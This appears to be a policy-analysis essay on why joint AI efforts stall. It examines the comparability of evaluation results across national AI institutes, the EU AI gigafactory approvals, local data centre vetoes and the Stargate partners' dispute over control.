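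Nine of the ten members, all but the United States, then tested agents, which are models that plan, use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the work, which had two strands.

In one strand, members tested whether two models would leak sensitive information or assist fraud, using about 1,500 tasks, 1,200 tools and nine languages. Two other models judged the results, and human graders checked their verdicts. The judges disagreed with the graders about 23% and about 28% of the time. In most languages the judges were too lenient, because they missed inconsistencies in the agents' actions.

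The testers had to decide which of the agents' tool names and tool instructions to translate, a problem that ordinary question-and-answer tests don't have. The agents passed about 40% of the English tests, slightly more than in other languages overall, but for some models and risks they did no better in English, or did worse. The highest pass rates in any language were about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. An earlier exercise with ordinary conversations had produced pass rates of up to 99%, although with different models and topics.

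In the other strand, three members ran two open models on public hacking tests. All three began with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Each member then changed some of the settings.

- When the testers raised the temperature, one model, called Model F, became less accurate, while Model E hardly changed.
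- Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model F tended to give up early, and Model E used the extra tokens without much to show for them.
- Removing a single tool or changing a single prompt made no significant difference.
- Faults in the test computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the models failed.

So only some of the choices mattered, and the testers couldn't have known which without trying them. They tested only two models and a few variations, so other models might respond differently. The computer faults are the most worrying result. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tasks, and faults affected 40% of the 60 it failed. If the testers drop those 24 tasks, its score rises from 40% to 53%. The model could still have solved them another way, so neither figure is obviously right.

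### Why a joint decision needs comparable results

Suppose institute A tests model 1 and institute B tests model 2. Each score combines the model's ability, θ, the effect of the institute's own methods, δ, and random error. The difference between the two scores is

(θ₁ − θ₂) + (δ_A − δ_B) + error.

The institutes want to know the first term, but they observe only the total. With 1,000 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error of each score is about 1.6 percentage points. Adding questions would reduce that error but would not change the second term, so a ten-point difference due to methods would remain.

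The institutes could both test the same reference model and subtract the difference between their scores from later results. This works only if the difference in their methods shifts every model's score by the same amount. If they ran their tests at different temperatures, a correction worked out on Model E would be wrong for Model F.

The problem gets worse when a decision depends on the score. Suppose the members of a coalition agree to delay any model that behaves safely in fewer than half of its test runs. If human graders would rate 40% of a model's runs as safe, the coalition should delay it. But a judge model that disagrees with the human graders on 23% of runs could rate anywhere from 17% of them as safe, if all its errors are too strict, to 63%, if all are too lenient. Two members using different judge models could therefore disagree in good faith about whether to delay the model.

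Enforcing an agreement on AI evaluation depends on an agreed measure. Without one, the model's developer would cite a lenient measure, and its partners couldn't show that it had broken the agreement. A large fine wouldn't help, because the parties couldn't agree on when to impose it.

### What the Network has settled so far

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and the UK's new role as coordinator.

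The narrower focus makes sense on the managerial view, because members can agree more easily on how to measure something than on what to do about it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would probably call it a retreat to shallower cooperation. Members also don't entirely share a purpose. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the American aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

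In February 2026, the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In July they met in Seoul and released their first best-practice guide.

| Document | What members agreed | What each evaluator still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus points, February 2026 | State the purpose before testing; describe methods so that others can repeat them; check quality; report uncertainty; consider different languages and cultures | Whether to start from a theory of how harm would occur; what to test first; what to disclose; how closely to follow a report template; how to test a whole AI system |
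| Best-practice guide, July 2026 | Score every model with the same criteria and graders; check judge models against people; keep full logs; tune prompts and report results on separate questions | Which benchmarks to run; whether to standardise prompts and settings; how many trials to run; what to cut when money is short |

The guide goes into much more practical detail. For example, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators adjust their prompts on roughly 70% to 80% of the questions and take the final score from the rest. Adjusting prompts on the same questions used for the final score tends to overstate what the model can do.

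Members left prompts and settings flexible because testers may need different ones for different models to find the most each can do. This is sensible, but it means two institutes can both follow the guide and still produce scores they can't compare.

The guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so each institute must decide for itself whether a score is alarming. It doesn't fully cover agents either, although members had already run a joint exercise on them. In November 2026 the researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even on a task as simple as booking a flight (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026).

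UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also summarises three members' papers on the open questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, and Canada argued for openness about everything except dangerous details. France advised evaluators with little money to ask first who will use a result and what result would change the next step. If more evaluators did this, fewer joint tests would end in reports that nobody acts on. But these are the views of individual institutes, and none of the papers covers theories of harm or report templates.

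The Network took 20 months from its founding to produce its first guide. Governments took about 30 months to get from the 1985 ozone convention to the first required cuts, so the Network's pace isn't evidence of bad faith. But unlike the chemicals that diplomats were negotiating over, AI models kept changing while the Network worked. Members say they will turn to AI agents next.

### CAISI's agreements and its budget

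CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with five developers. It announced the ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that CAISI can test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so its staff can see what the models can do. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Microsoft agreed to develop shared test data and procedures with CAISI and signed a similar agreement with UK AISI, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government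 Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

These agreements did become operational, but CAISI's budget hasn't grown with them. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A government loan spread over two years brings the total to about $15 million. The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it on AI readiness, and $26 million for a minimal version.

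IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for compute. IFP is campaigning for a larger budget, but others agree that CAISI is short of money. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more at private companies.

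UK AISI has far more resources than CAISI. It has £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

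This comparison favours the managerial view, because neither institute can compel developers to act, yet the one with more money and staff has more visible results. It is imperfect evidence, though, because CAISI does some of its work in secret and UK AISI has closer ties to the rest of its government.

### Rich signatories also fail to deliver

CAISI also fits the managerial view poorly, because it belongs to the richest country in the Network. IFP points out that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The US government can easily afford a proper testing body, so CAISI's lack of capacity reflects a choice not to fund one.

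Money also doesn't explain what happened to CAISI in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. By November the government had renamed it CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its title, but still hadn't appointed a permanent head.

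Lack of capacity is also a weak explanation for why some companies signed the Seoul commitments but published no safety framework, since writing one costs very little compared with training a frontier model. It also fits poorly with the record of the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution, which had clear terms and gave its parties enough time. Some parties still missed their targets, and those with greater political capacity did no better than the rest.

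Chayes and Chayes partly answer this objection. They doubted that even rich Western states could build regulatory systems sure to achieve their aims. After the 1991 Gulf War, for instance, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where one would expect export controls to work best. Well-funded parties can also lack a method because nobody has invented it yet. UK AISI is well funded, but it and its partners found that judge models disagreed with people about a quarter of the time.

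This explanation works for difficult tasks, such as testing agents in nine languages, but is much weaker for easy ones. A company doesn't need technical help to post a document online, and CAISI already knew how to publish its reports when it stopped. The House science committee has unanimously backed Obernolte's bill, which would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million a year. The money should pay for more and better tests, but the reports will stay unpublished until the administration changes its mind.

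## The case that too many parties, including local ones, must consent

A large joint project may need dozens of approvals, and it stalls if one party refuses or takes too long to answer. This can happen even if nobody cheats and everybody has the staff and money to do the job. By contrast, CAISI needs only one administration's agreement to publish its reports again.

### Seventy clearances in Oakland

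The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky described the problem in *Implementation* (1973), their study of a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. In 1966 the US Economic Development Administration promised about $23 million for public works there, chiefly a port terminal and an aircraft hangar. It expected the projects to create some 3,000 jobs for unemployed residents. The agency had the money, and hardly anyone objected to new jobs. Yet by 1969 it had spent only about $3 million, and few people had found work through the programme.

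Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decisions, many of which needed more than one party's agreement, for a total of 70 agreements. Each of the 70 was a clearance point, where a particular party must agree before a project can continue. Most of the parties liked the programme's aims. But some had other commitments or preferred a different project, some were in no hurry, and others disagreed about who was in charge or which legal procedure applied.

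If n clearances are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is pⁿ. This falls surprisingly fast.

| Chance of success at each clearance | Chance that all 70 succeed | Number of clearances at which failure becomes the likelier outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 69 |
| 95% | 2.8% | 14 |
| 90% | 0.06% | 7 |

This arithmetic makes almost every large project look hopeless, yet people do finish large projects. Elinor Bowen's *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982) points out that a party that refuses once can be asked again. If each attempt at a clearance has a 95% chance, two attempts both fail only 0.25% of the time, so allowing one retry raises the chance of getting all 70 clearances from 2.8% to 84%. Officials can also negotiate several clearances at once. If they settled the 70 in seven packages, each with a 95% chance, they would succeed 70%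 of the time without retries.

The assumption that the clearances are independent is also doubtful. If a single factor, such as a president's backing, decided all 70 together, the project would succeed 95% of the time, even though each clearance would be no easier to get than before.

But retries take time. At 95% per clearance, an average of 3.5 of the 70 parties will refuse at first, and someone has to return to each with a better argument or offer. Even parties that agree at once need time to read the papers and hold a meeting. If each clearance takes three weeks, all 70 take about four years in sequence, or three weeks if they proceed at the same time. Given Bowen's reply, outright failure is much less likely, but long delays are still possible, and the order of the approvals can matter as much as their number.

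### Which parties can block a deal

Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic treats every clearance alike. The political scientist George Tsebelis instead considered what each party wants. In *Veto Players* (2002), he defined a veto player as an actor who must agree before the status quo can change. Adding veto players makes change harder only if they want something different from the existing ones.

Suppose two companies want to build a compute pool where none exists. The ideal size is 100 megawatts for one and 60 for the other. If each dislikes an excess as much as an equal shortfall, it will accept any pool up to twice its ideal size rather than have none. The first will therefore accept up to 200 megawatts and the second up to 120, so they can agree on any size up to 120. A third company whose ideal is 80 megawatts would accept up to 160, so requiring its consent rules out nothing. Tsebelis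 calls this absorption. But requiring the consent of a town whose ideal is 10 megawatts lowers the limit to 20, and if the town wants no data centre at all, no size is acceptable to everyone.

In Pressman and Wildavsky's model, the third company would reduce the chance of success as much as either town would. Tsebelis's account also implies that asking the second town again with the same plan will get the same answer. The companies would have to change the offer, perhaps by paying for the town's electricity or moving the noisiest equipment.

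In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), Fritz Scharpf studied what happens when the veto players are governments. He compared the European Community with West Germany, where the federal government and the states jointly ran programmes such as regional aid and university building. He found that in both, central decisions depended directly on the member governments, which had to agree unanimously or nearly so. Each government could hold out for its own share. If they failed to agree, existing policies continued, even ones that most of them thought poor.

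Governments in this position often reach agreement by giving everyone something. The resulting programme may spread its money widely and be hard to redirect later. Scharpf thought governments could do better when they treated the matter as a common problem, but that they found this hard to sustain while bargaining over who would pay.

### Europe's AI gigafactories

The European Union's AI gigafactories need a long series of approvals, several of which involve many governments. A gigafactory is a very large computing centre that a consortium of companies will build and run. The EU and the host country will pay up to about a third of the cost of the computing equipment and get computing time in return.

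The European Commission announced the plan in February 2025 and asked who might be interested. By June it had received 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, far more than it had expected, and it planned to open the official call for bids in the last quarter of that year (*Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest*, 2025). The call depended on several other decisions. EuroHPC, the EU's joint undertaking for supercomputers, needed a wider legal mandate. It told member states that it then had to sign a joint procurement agreement with participating countries, and that any country wanting to host a centre had to promise its share of the money before the call opened.

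| Consent | Early target | What had happened by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU governments amend the EuroHPC regulation | In time for a call in late 2025 | In force on 20 January 2026 |
| Countries sign the joint procurement agreement | February 2026 | 18 had signed by 30 July 2026 |
| EuroHPC opens the call | Last quarter of 2025 | Opened on 30 July 2026 |
| Host countries make binding promises of money | Six weeks before bids close, so 1 October 2026 | Some countries still needed time for their budgets in November |
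| Companies form consortia and bid | 12 November 2026 | Deadline now 30 December for large centres and 4 February 2027 for medium ones |
| Local and regional authorities provide a site | Depends on the bid | Catalonia agreed in November to sell the land for one |
| Somebody guarantees a grid connection | Depends on the bid | Portugal guaranteed one on 26 November |
| EuroHPC selects the winners and signs contracts | Early 2027 | Not yet due |

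Amending the EuroHPC regulation took six months, although few people opposed the change. National officials met six times between July and November 2025 and rewrote the procurement rules, the countries' voting rights and the safeguards against unwelcome foreign partners, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). The governments had to consult the European Parliament but did not need its consent. Parliament backed the proposal by 604 votes to 37.

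Officials also saved some time. The regulation would normally have taken effect 20 days after publication, on 9 February 2026 at the earliest. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026) describes how officials asked governments in December for written objections within two days, received none, and brought the date forward to 20 January. This is the kind of shortcut Bowen had in mind, but it saved less than three weeks, and the call was already late.

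The call then slipped from February to May, and again to July. The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* quotes Maria Nowicka of the think tank Interface, who said "I think I've lost count" when asked about the delays. When the call opened, Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* listed 18 countries that had signed the procurement agreement.

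Countries took even longer to promise money. EuroHPC had already relaxed the rule that they must commit before the call. In its *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), EuroHPC JU told companies that the promises would be only indicative at first and would become binding six weeks before bids closed. On 5 November it postponed the deadline for medium-sized centres so that all countries could finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called the delay very regrettable but said that member states had asked for it, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). National parliaments have to approve the spending, and they work to a yearly budget calendar.

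Even these promises cover only the first phase. The EU has secured €1 billion for it, enough to give four medium-sized centres €100 million each and three large ones €200 million each. It plans to spend another €4 billion when the centres expand, but that depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and needs the agreement of all 27 governments. Four-fifths of the EU's planned contribution therefore still depends on the kind of decision Scharpf warned about.

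The plan has also changed as he would expect. It began as four or five centres with roughly 100,000 advanced chips each. It now provides for seven, four of which can start with 25,000 chips and grow to 75,000. EuroHPC JU expects them to be in at least seven countries (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, called the national approach "completely stupid" and wanted something larger that served all of Europe. Smaller centres let countries such as Denmark and the Czech Republic take part, but they also mean more budgets to approve. In Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*, Virkkunen gave this as a reason for the November delay.

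The companies also had to agree with each other. By June, the field had narrowed from about 70 interested companies to about ten groups. In October, the EU extended the deadline for bids after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On 25 November, it gave bidders for the large centres more time. A few days later, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the telecoms company Vodafone and the cloud provider Ionos had left a consortium led by the builder Hochtief, which now has to find new partners or give up (summarised in Presse Augsburg's *Bericht*).

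Some of this shrinkage is normal, because expressing interest takes little effort and most of the 76 candidates could not win one of the seven centres. Delay probably caused some of it too. A person familiar with the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, said the long and complicated process had made the company less keen. The company is building its own data centre near Berlin. If a late approval makes partners leave, each delay lowers the chance of passing the next clearance, and the odds are worse than the simple arithmetic implies.

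Another possible explanation is that the centres aren't worth building. Industry experts cited in Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* say few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They also complain that public money covers the computing equipment but not the building, staff or electricity. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive wants industry and governments to guarantee demand before he takes part. If these doubts are justified, some bidders are right to withdraw, and their failed bids wouldn't count as stalls.

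The evidence on demand is mixed, however. The Czech company České Radiokomunikace is already building a data centre near Prague and will run it whether or not it wins EU support, according to e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování*. Like Schwarz, it evidently thinks computing capacity is worth paying for. Both companies may want the capacity but doubt that the shared programme is worth waiting for.

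Local consent hasn't yet caused much of the delay. Catalonia's government wants a centre at Móra la Nova, a small town on the Ebro, and in November 2026 it agreed to sell the consortium more than 132,000 square metres of industrial land. RTVE's *El Govern mou fitxa per impulsar la gigafactoria d'IA* (2026) reports that two days earlier more than a thousand people had marched nearby against data centres and other large rural projects. Segre's *Aprobada la venta del suelo para la gigafactoría de IA* says a regional planning commission was due to approve the necessary change of land use the day after the sale.

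Portugal took a similar approach to electricity. Its cabinet gave the national bid a special status that guarantees a connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes if the bid wins, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). Both governments are working on local approvals while Brussels works on EU approvals, so the local steps need not add to the total delay. But construction has not begun on any EU-funded gigafactory, and residents often fight hardest when construction is about to start.

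EuroHPC expects the winners to begin operating within 18 months of signing their contracts. If they sign in early 2027, the first centres could open in the second half of 2028, more than three years after the announcement. The legal, budgetary and consortium steps would take about two of those years, before any construction begins.

### States that agreed to share a waste site

A local veto is the power of a town, county, state or its voters to refuse a site or permit for a facility that others have agreed to build. It is a particular problem when people want the facility to exist but don't want to live beside it. The history of radioactive waste in the United States shows how much trouble a local refusal can cause.

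Hospitals, laboratories and nuclear power stations produce low-level radioactive waste, such as contaminated gloves, filters and tools. By 1979 only three commercial sites accepted it, in South Carolina, Nevada and Washington state. All three states were tired of taking the whole country's waste. The governors of Nevada and Washington closed their sites for a time, and South Carolina cut the amount it would accept.

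Congress responded with the Low-Level Radioactive Waste Policy Act of 1980. It made each state responsible for its own waste and encouraged neighbouring states to form compacts, agreements between states that Congress has to approve. The members of a compact would share a disposal site, and from 1986 they could refuse waste from anywhere else. Most states joined a compact, but each compact still had to choose one member to host the site, and that member had to choose a county.

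None of the compacts without a site had built one by 1985, so Congress amended the law. The three existing sites would stay open to other states until the end of 1992, and states that missed a series of deadlines would face growing penalties:

- They would have to pay surcharges to dispose of their waste.
- They could later lose access to the existing sites altogether.
- From 1996, a state without a solution would have to take ownership of its producers' waste and become liable for any harm it caused.

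By then, New York had begun looking for its own site. It considered land in Allegany and Cortland counties, where residents protested and physically blocked the state's surveyors. The state and both counties challenged the law, and in *New York v. United States* (1992) the Supreme Court struck down the third penalty but upheld the other two. The majority held that Congress could attach conditions to money and access, but could not force a state to regulate waste as Congress wished or to take ownership of it.

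Nebraska's experience is evidence against an argument that supporters of the enforcement view could make, that the compacts failed because the Court removed the strongest punishment. Nebraska's compact chose a site in Boyd County, where many residents objected, and the state refused to license it in 1998. The compact's commission sued, and a federal judge found that Nebraska had acted in bad faith. The state eventually agreed to pay about $141 million. The agreement had proved enforceable, but the other members still had no site.

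By 1999, states had spent nearly $600 million looking for waste sites without opening a new one under the compacts, according to the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress. The need for new sites had become less urgent because producers had reduced the volume of their waste, the South Carolina site had stayed open, and a private company was accepting some types of waste in Utah. Some states therefore had a good reason to stop looking, so the compacts are a less clear case of stalling than they first appear.

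One new compact site eventually opened in Andrews County, Texas, in 2012. Andrews is a dry, thinly populated oil county whose leaders wanted the business, and it receives a share of the site's revenue. Even there, voters approved a $75 million bond for the project in 2009 by only three votes.

The compacts fit Tsebelis's account better than the arithmetic of 70 clearances. The states obtained most of their clearances easily, including congressional approval, but these did little good without a community to host the facility. Retrying rarely helped, because developers kept returning to communities that didn't want the facility on any terms. They finally succeeded with one that was willing to accept it in return for payment.

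### Data centres on the ballot

A data centre is much less frightening than a waste dump, but many Americans now feel much the same about living near either. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The clearest exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Other counts of the measures run as high as 46, depending on which ones they include.

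Headlines made the ballot results sound more absolute than they were. The title of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) claims that all ten states voted for bans, but the article identifies at least six places that banned construction outright. Many of the other measures restrict size, pause approvals for as little as 180 days or require a public vote. One in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another vote can reverse it.

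The most common limit was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts. That would allow an ordinary data centre but effectively ban a one-gigawatt AI campus, which needs 40 times as much power.

So far, though, local bans have stopped few projects. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* counts more than 300 bans but only three delayed developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that companies expect to bring online by 2027. State laws often protect projects that already have their approvals, and some towns have banned data centres where nobody had proposed one. The count misses projects that developers abandoned early or never proposed because they expected a fight. Still, local bans can explain only a small part of the widespread delays in American construction.

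A state can block far more than a town can, because a company that dislikes one town's rules can try the next. In 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican and until then an unlikely opponent of the industry, ordered a freeze on new data centre projects in what had been one of its favourite states while officials collected information on how developers and technology companies pay for electricity. He then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wants an immediate moratorium, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

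The Texas freeze disrupted plans for several sites in a venture between Google and the investment firm Blackstone. The venture, known internally as Project Braid, started with $5 billion from Blackstone and plans to rent out Google's AI chips from 2027. The Business Times' *Google, Blackstone cloud venture faces delays at data centre sites*, which relies largely on unnamed sources, reports this disruption and two other problems. Another site had the wrong transformers, and replacements can take almost a year to arrive. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, Google dropped the developer Crusoe, took over the project and had to apply for permits again. Local officials told residents that the new version would be smaller.

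The sources say that Google acted in Cheyenne because it had lost confidence in Crusoe's ability to deliver. The dispute between the partners came first and created the permit problem, so Cheyenne should not be counted as another local refusal. A project may lose clearances it already has when its partner or plan changes, so the number it still needs can rise as well as fall.

Executives at the venture reportedly now give data-centre projects a 50% chance of meeting their delivery dates, down from 90% three years ago. If a company needs four particular sites to open on time, and their chances are independent, its chance of getting all four has fallen from 66% to 6%. Its chance is much better if it can use any four sites from a larger group. Project Braid has identified 29 possible locations, and its chief executive says it will still deliver 500 megawatts in 2027.

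Having many possible sites protects well against a local veto but less well against a state freeze, which can rule out several sites at once. It is also harder for partners to switch sites than for a single company. Google could decide by itself to take over in Cheyenne, but five equal partners would all have to approve a new site. If each independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, all five would agree 77% of the time. The waste compacts were in an even weaker position because each had committed to finding a site inside one chosen state.

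### What residents object to

Opponents of data centres worry about utility bills, water supplies and air pollution. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. In a poll by Ohio Northern University, 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their own communities, with little difference between cities and farming areas.

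The promise of jobs carries limited weight because running a large centre takes far fewer people than building it. A town may well get a useful amount of tax, though less if officials have offered tax breaks to attract the project.

Residents also have a fairness argument. A developer, an investor and a cloud company can sign an agreement that profits all three but harms people who never agreed to it. Suppose the signatories gain 100 and the town suffers harm worth 130. Without a local veto, they will build, for a net loss of 30. A veto lets the town refuse. If the harm is only 30, the signatories can offer the town 50 and still keep 50. In both cases, the veto produces a better result than ignoring the town.

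This is a good reason not to treat every local refusal as a failure of implementation. The original agreement may have looked beneficial only because it left out some of the costs. An honest estimate of whether a project's benefits exceed the remaining cost of finishing it has to include the costs to neighbours.

The argument works less well when a bargain is impossible. A company may be unable to prove that it will keep electricity bills down for 20 years, and residents who expect it to break its word will reject even a generous offer. A ten-year ban blocks good offers as well as bad ones. The people who would benefit from a computing centre mostly live elsewhere and have no vote in the town. If every community reasons the same way, no centre gets built, even if its benefits would easily outweigh the harm. The waste compacts came close to that result.

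Communities also differ in their power to veto projects. Mother Jones notes that companies are more likely to put data centres in communities of colour, and describes how Black-led groups in Memphis fought pollution from xAI's local facility and the lack of public oversight. If wealthy towns can keep data centres out and poorer ones can't, vetoes may just move the harm to the people least able to resist it. Environmental campaigners conclude that every community should have a real say. That would be fairer, but it would add clearances unless developers started consulting residents before choosing a site and signing with partners.

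Developers already have a commercial reason to seek local approval. National Law Review advises them to reach out early about power, water and jobs, and reports that approved sites are becoming more valuable because competing sites are harder to build. A company that owns an approved site therefore benefits when local people oppose new ones. A new compute pool starts with no approved sites, so it may have to rent or buy capacity from the companies it hoped to depend on less.

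### Why evaluation is less exposed

Shared evaluation avoids most of these problems because it doesn't need a special site. Testers can connect to a model over the internet and run their tools on rented machines. They don't need planning permission or a new substation, and if one cloud provider turns them away they can use another. A few kinds of test need particular premises, such as a secure room for classified work or a laboratory for biological experiments, but these can usually be in existing buildings.

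Losing one member also matters less for a joint test than for a compute pool. A pool that loses one of its six investors may not have enough money to open, but a joint test of six developers' models is still useful with five. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, all six will agree 74% of the time, but at least five will agree 97% of the time. When the International Network tested AI agents, nine of its ten members went ahead without the United States.

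This advantage disappears if members give each other a veto over the test questions, the scoring or the publication of results. If six developers must all approve 12 such decisions, they need 72 clearances, slightly more than Pressman and Wildavsky counted in Oakland. They can avoid this by agreeing on the main rules once, as a package, and leaving the rest to staff or a majority vote.

A joint evaluation can do without a particular town, cloud provider or partner, but the developer's consent is difficult to avoid. Only the company that owns an unreleased model can give testers access to it, and they can't learn what they need to know about it by testing a different one.

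## Disputes over who controls jointly built compute

The owner of a data centre can refuse its partners access unless a contract guarantees it, much as the owner of a model can refuse testers. Joint computing projects can stall because the partners can't agree who should have that power. Partners with plenty of money and all their permits can still spend a year arguing about who picks the sites and who owns the buildings.

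### What a contract leaves open

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out a theory of why ownership matters in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), and Hart and John Moore extended it in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). Their starting point is that every contract is incomplete. A contract for a data centre can fix the rent and the number of megawatts, but its drafters can't know which chips will be on sale in four years or how much cooling those chips will need. Grossman and Hart define ownership as the right to decide what happens in the cases the drafters didn't foresee.

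This right matters most after one partner has spent money it can't get back. Hold-up means using a partner's sunk investment to demand better terms after the deal is signed. Suppose a builder spends 60 on a data centre designed around one AI company's machines. The building is worth 100 to that company but only 10 to any other tenant, who would have to tear out the cooling and wiring. They agree on a total rent of 80, so the builder and the company each expect to gain 20.

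Suppose a builder spends 60 on a building for an AI company. Once the building is finished, the company finds a gap in the contract and uses it to renegotiate the rent. The builder can settle or rent the building to someone else for 10. Settling is worth 90 more to the two of them together. If they split that 90 equally, the builder gets 10 + 45 = 55 and loses 5 on a project that created 40 of value. A builder who expects this won't build, or will build something cheaper and more ordinary.

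The builder ends up with (v + o)/2, where v is the building's value to the intended tenant and o is what another tenant would pay. If the building costs c, the builder breaks even only if o is at least 2c − v. In the example, another tenant would have to be willing to pay 20. A builder is therefore much safer with a facility that many companies could use.

Hart and Moore argued that the asset should belong to the partner whose investment matters most, because ownership strengthens the owner's incentive to invest and weakens everyone else's. They advised against giving two partners a veto over the same asset. Suppose one partner could spend 10 on an improvement worth 15. If it needs the other's consent to use the building, it will have to share the gain and get only 7.5, so it won't invest. A sole owner that could run the building without help would keep all 15.

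The theory leaves out factors that matter in practice, such as reputation. Long contracts also help. In a 1987 study of American coal supply, the economist Paul Joskow found that mines and power stations signed longer contracts when they depended more on each other.

### How Stargate's partners fell out

OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes it as "a new company" that intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres for OpenAI over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were to be SoftBank, OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. SoftBank would have "financial responsibility" and OpenAI "operational responsibility", and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, would be chairman.

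The partners were still finalising their agreements, and this division of labour left much unsettled. Choosing a site is an operational decision, but it largely determines how much the financial partner has to spend. The announcement also did not specify who would own the finished buildings.

Stargate progressed slowly. In March 2025, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the company had not yet signed any Stargate contract, Data Center Dynamics reported. In June, Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, told analysts that Stargate was "still in formation", according to CRN's *Oracle Q4 Earnings*.

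The Wall Street Journal reported in July that OpenAI and SoftBank were in conflict. According to Axios' summary of the report, *OpenAI's data center ambitions collide with reality* (2025), the two had not completed a single deal six months after announcing Stargate, and they now expected to start only one small data centre by the end of the year. The next day OpenAI announced that it would develop 4.5 gigawatts with Oracle. It called this capacity Stargate too, although SoftBank had no part in the deal and had registered the trademark. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) no longer describes Stargate as a company with four shareholders, but as OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which covers its deals with Oracle, SoftBank and others.

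SoftBank seemed unsure whether Oracle and OpenAI's own projects were part of Stargate. On 7 August it conceded for the first time that Stargate was behind schedule, and said it was seeking a consensus with Oracle and MGX, according to Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Concedes Stargate Project With OpenAI Needs More Time* (2025). SoftBank's *FY25Q1 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2025) records two different answers from its chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, on the same day. He first told analysts that SoftBank regarded Oracle and OpenAI's own projects as distinct from Stargate. When another analyst asked about the 4.5 gigawatts, he said SoftBank had not yet settled whether deals that excluded it belonged to Stargate.

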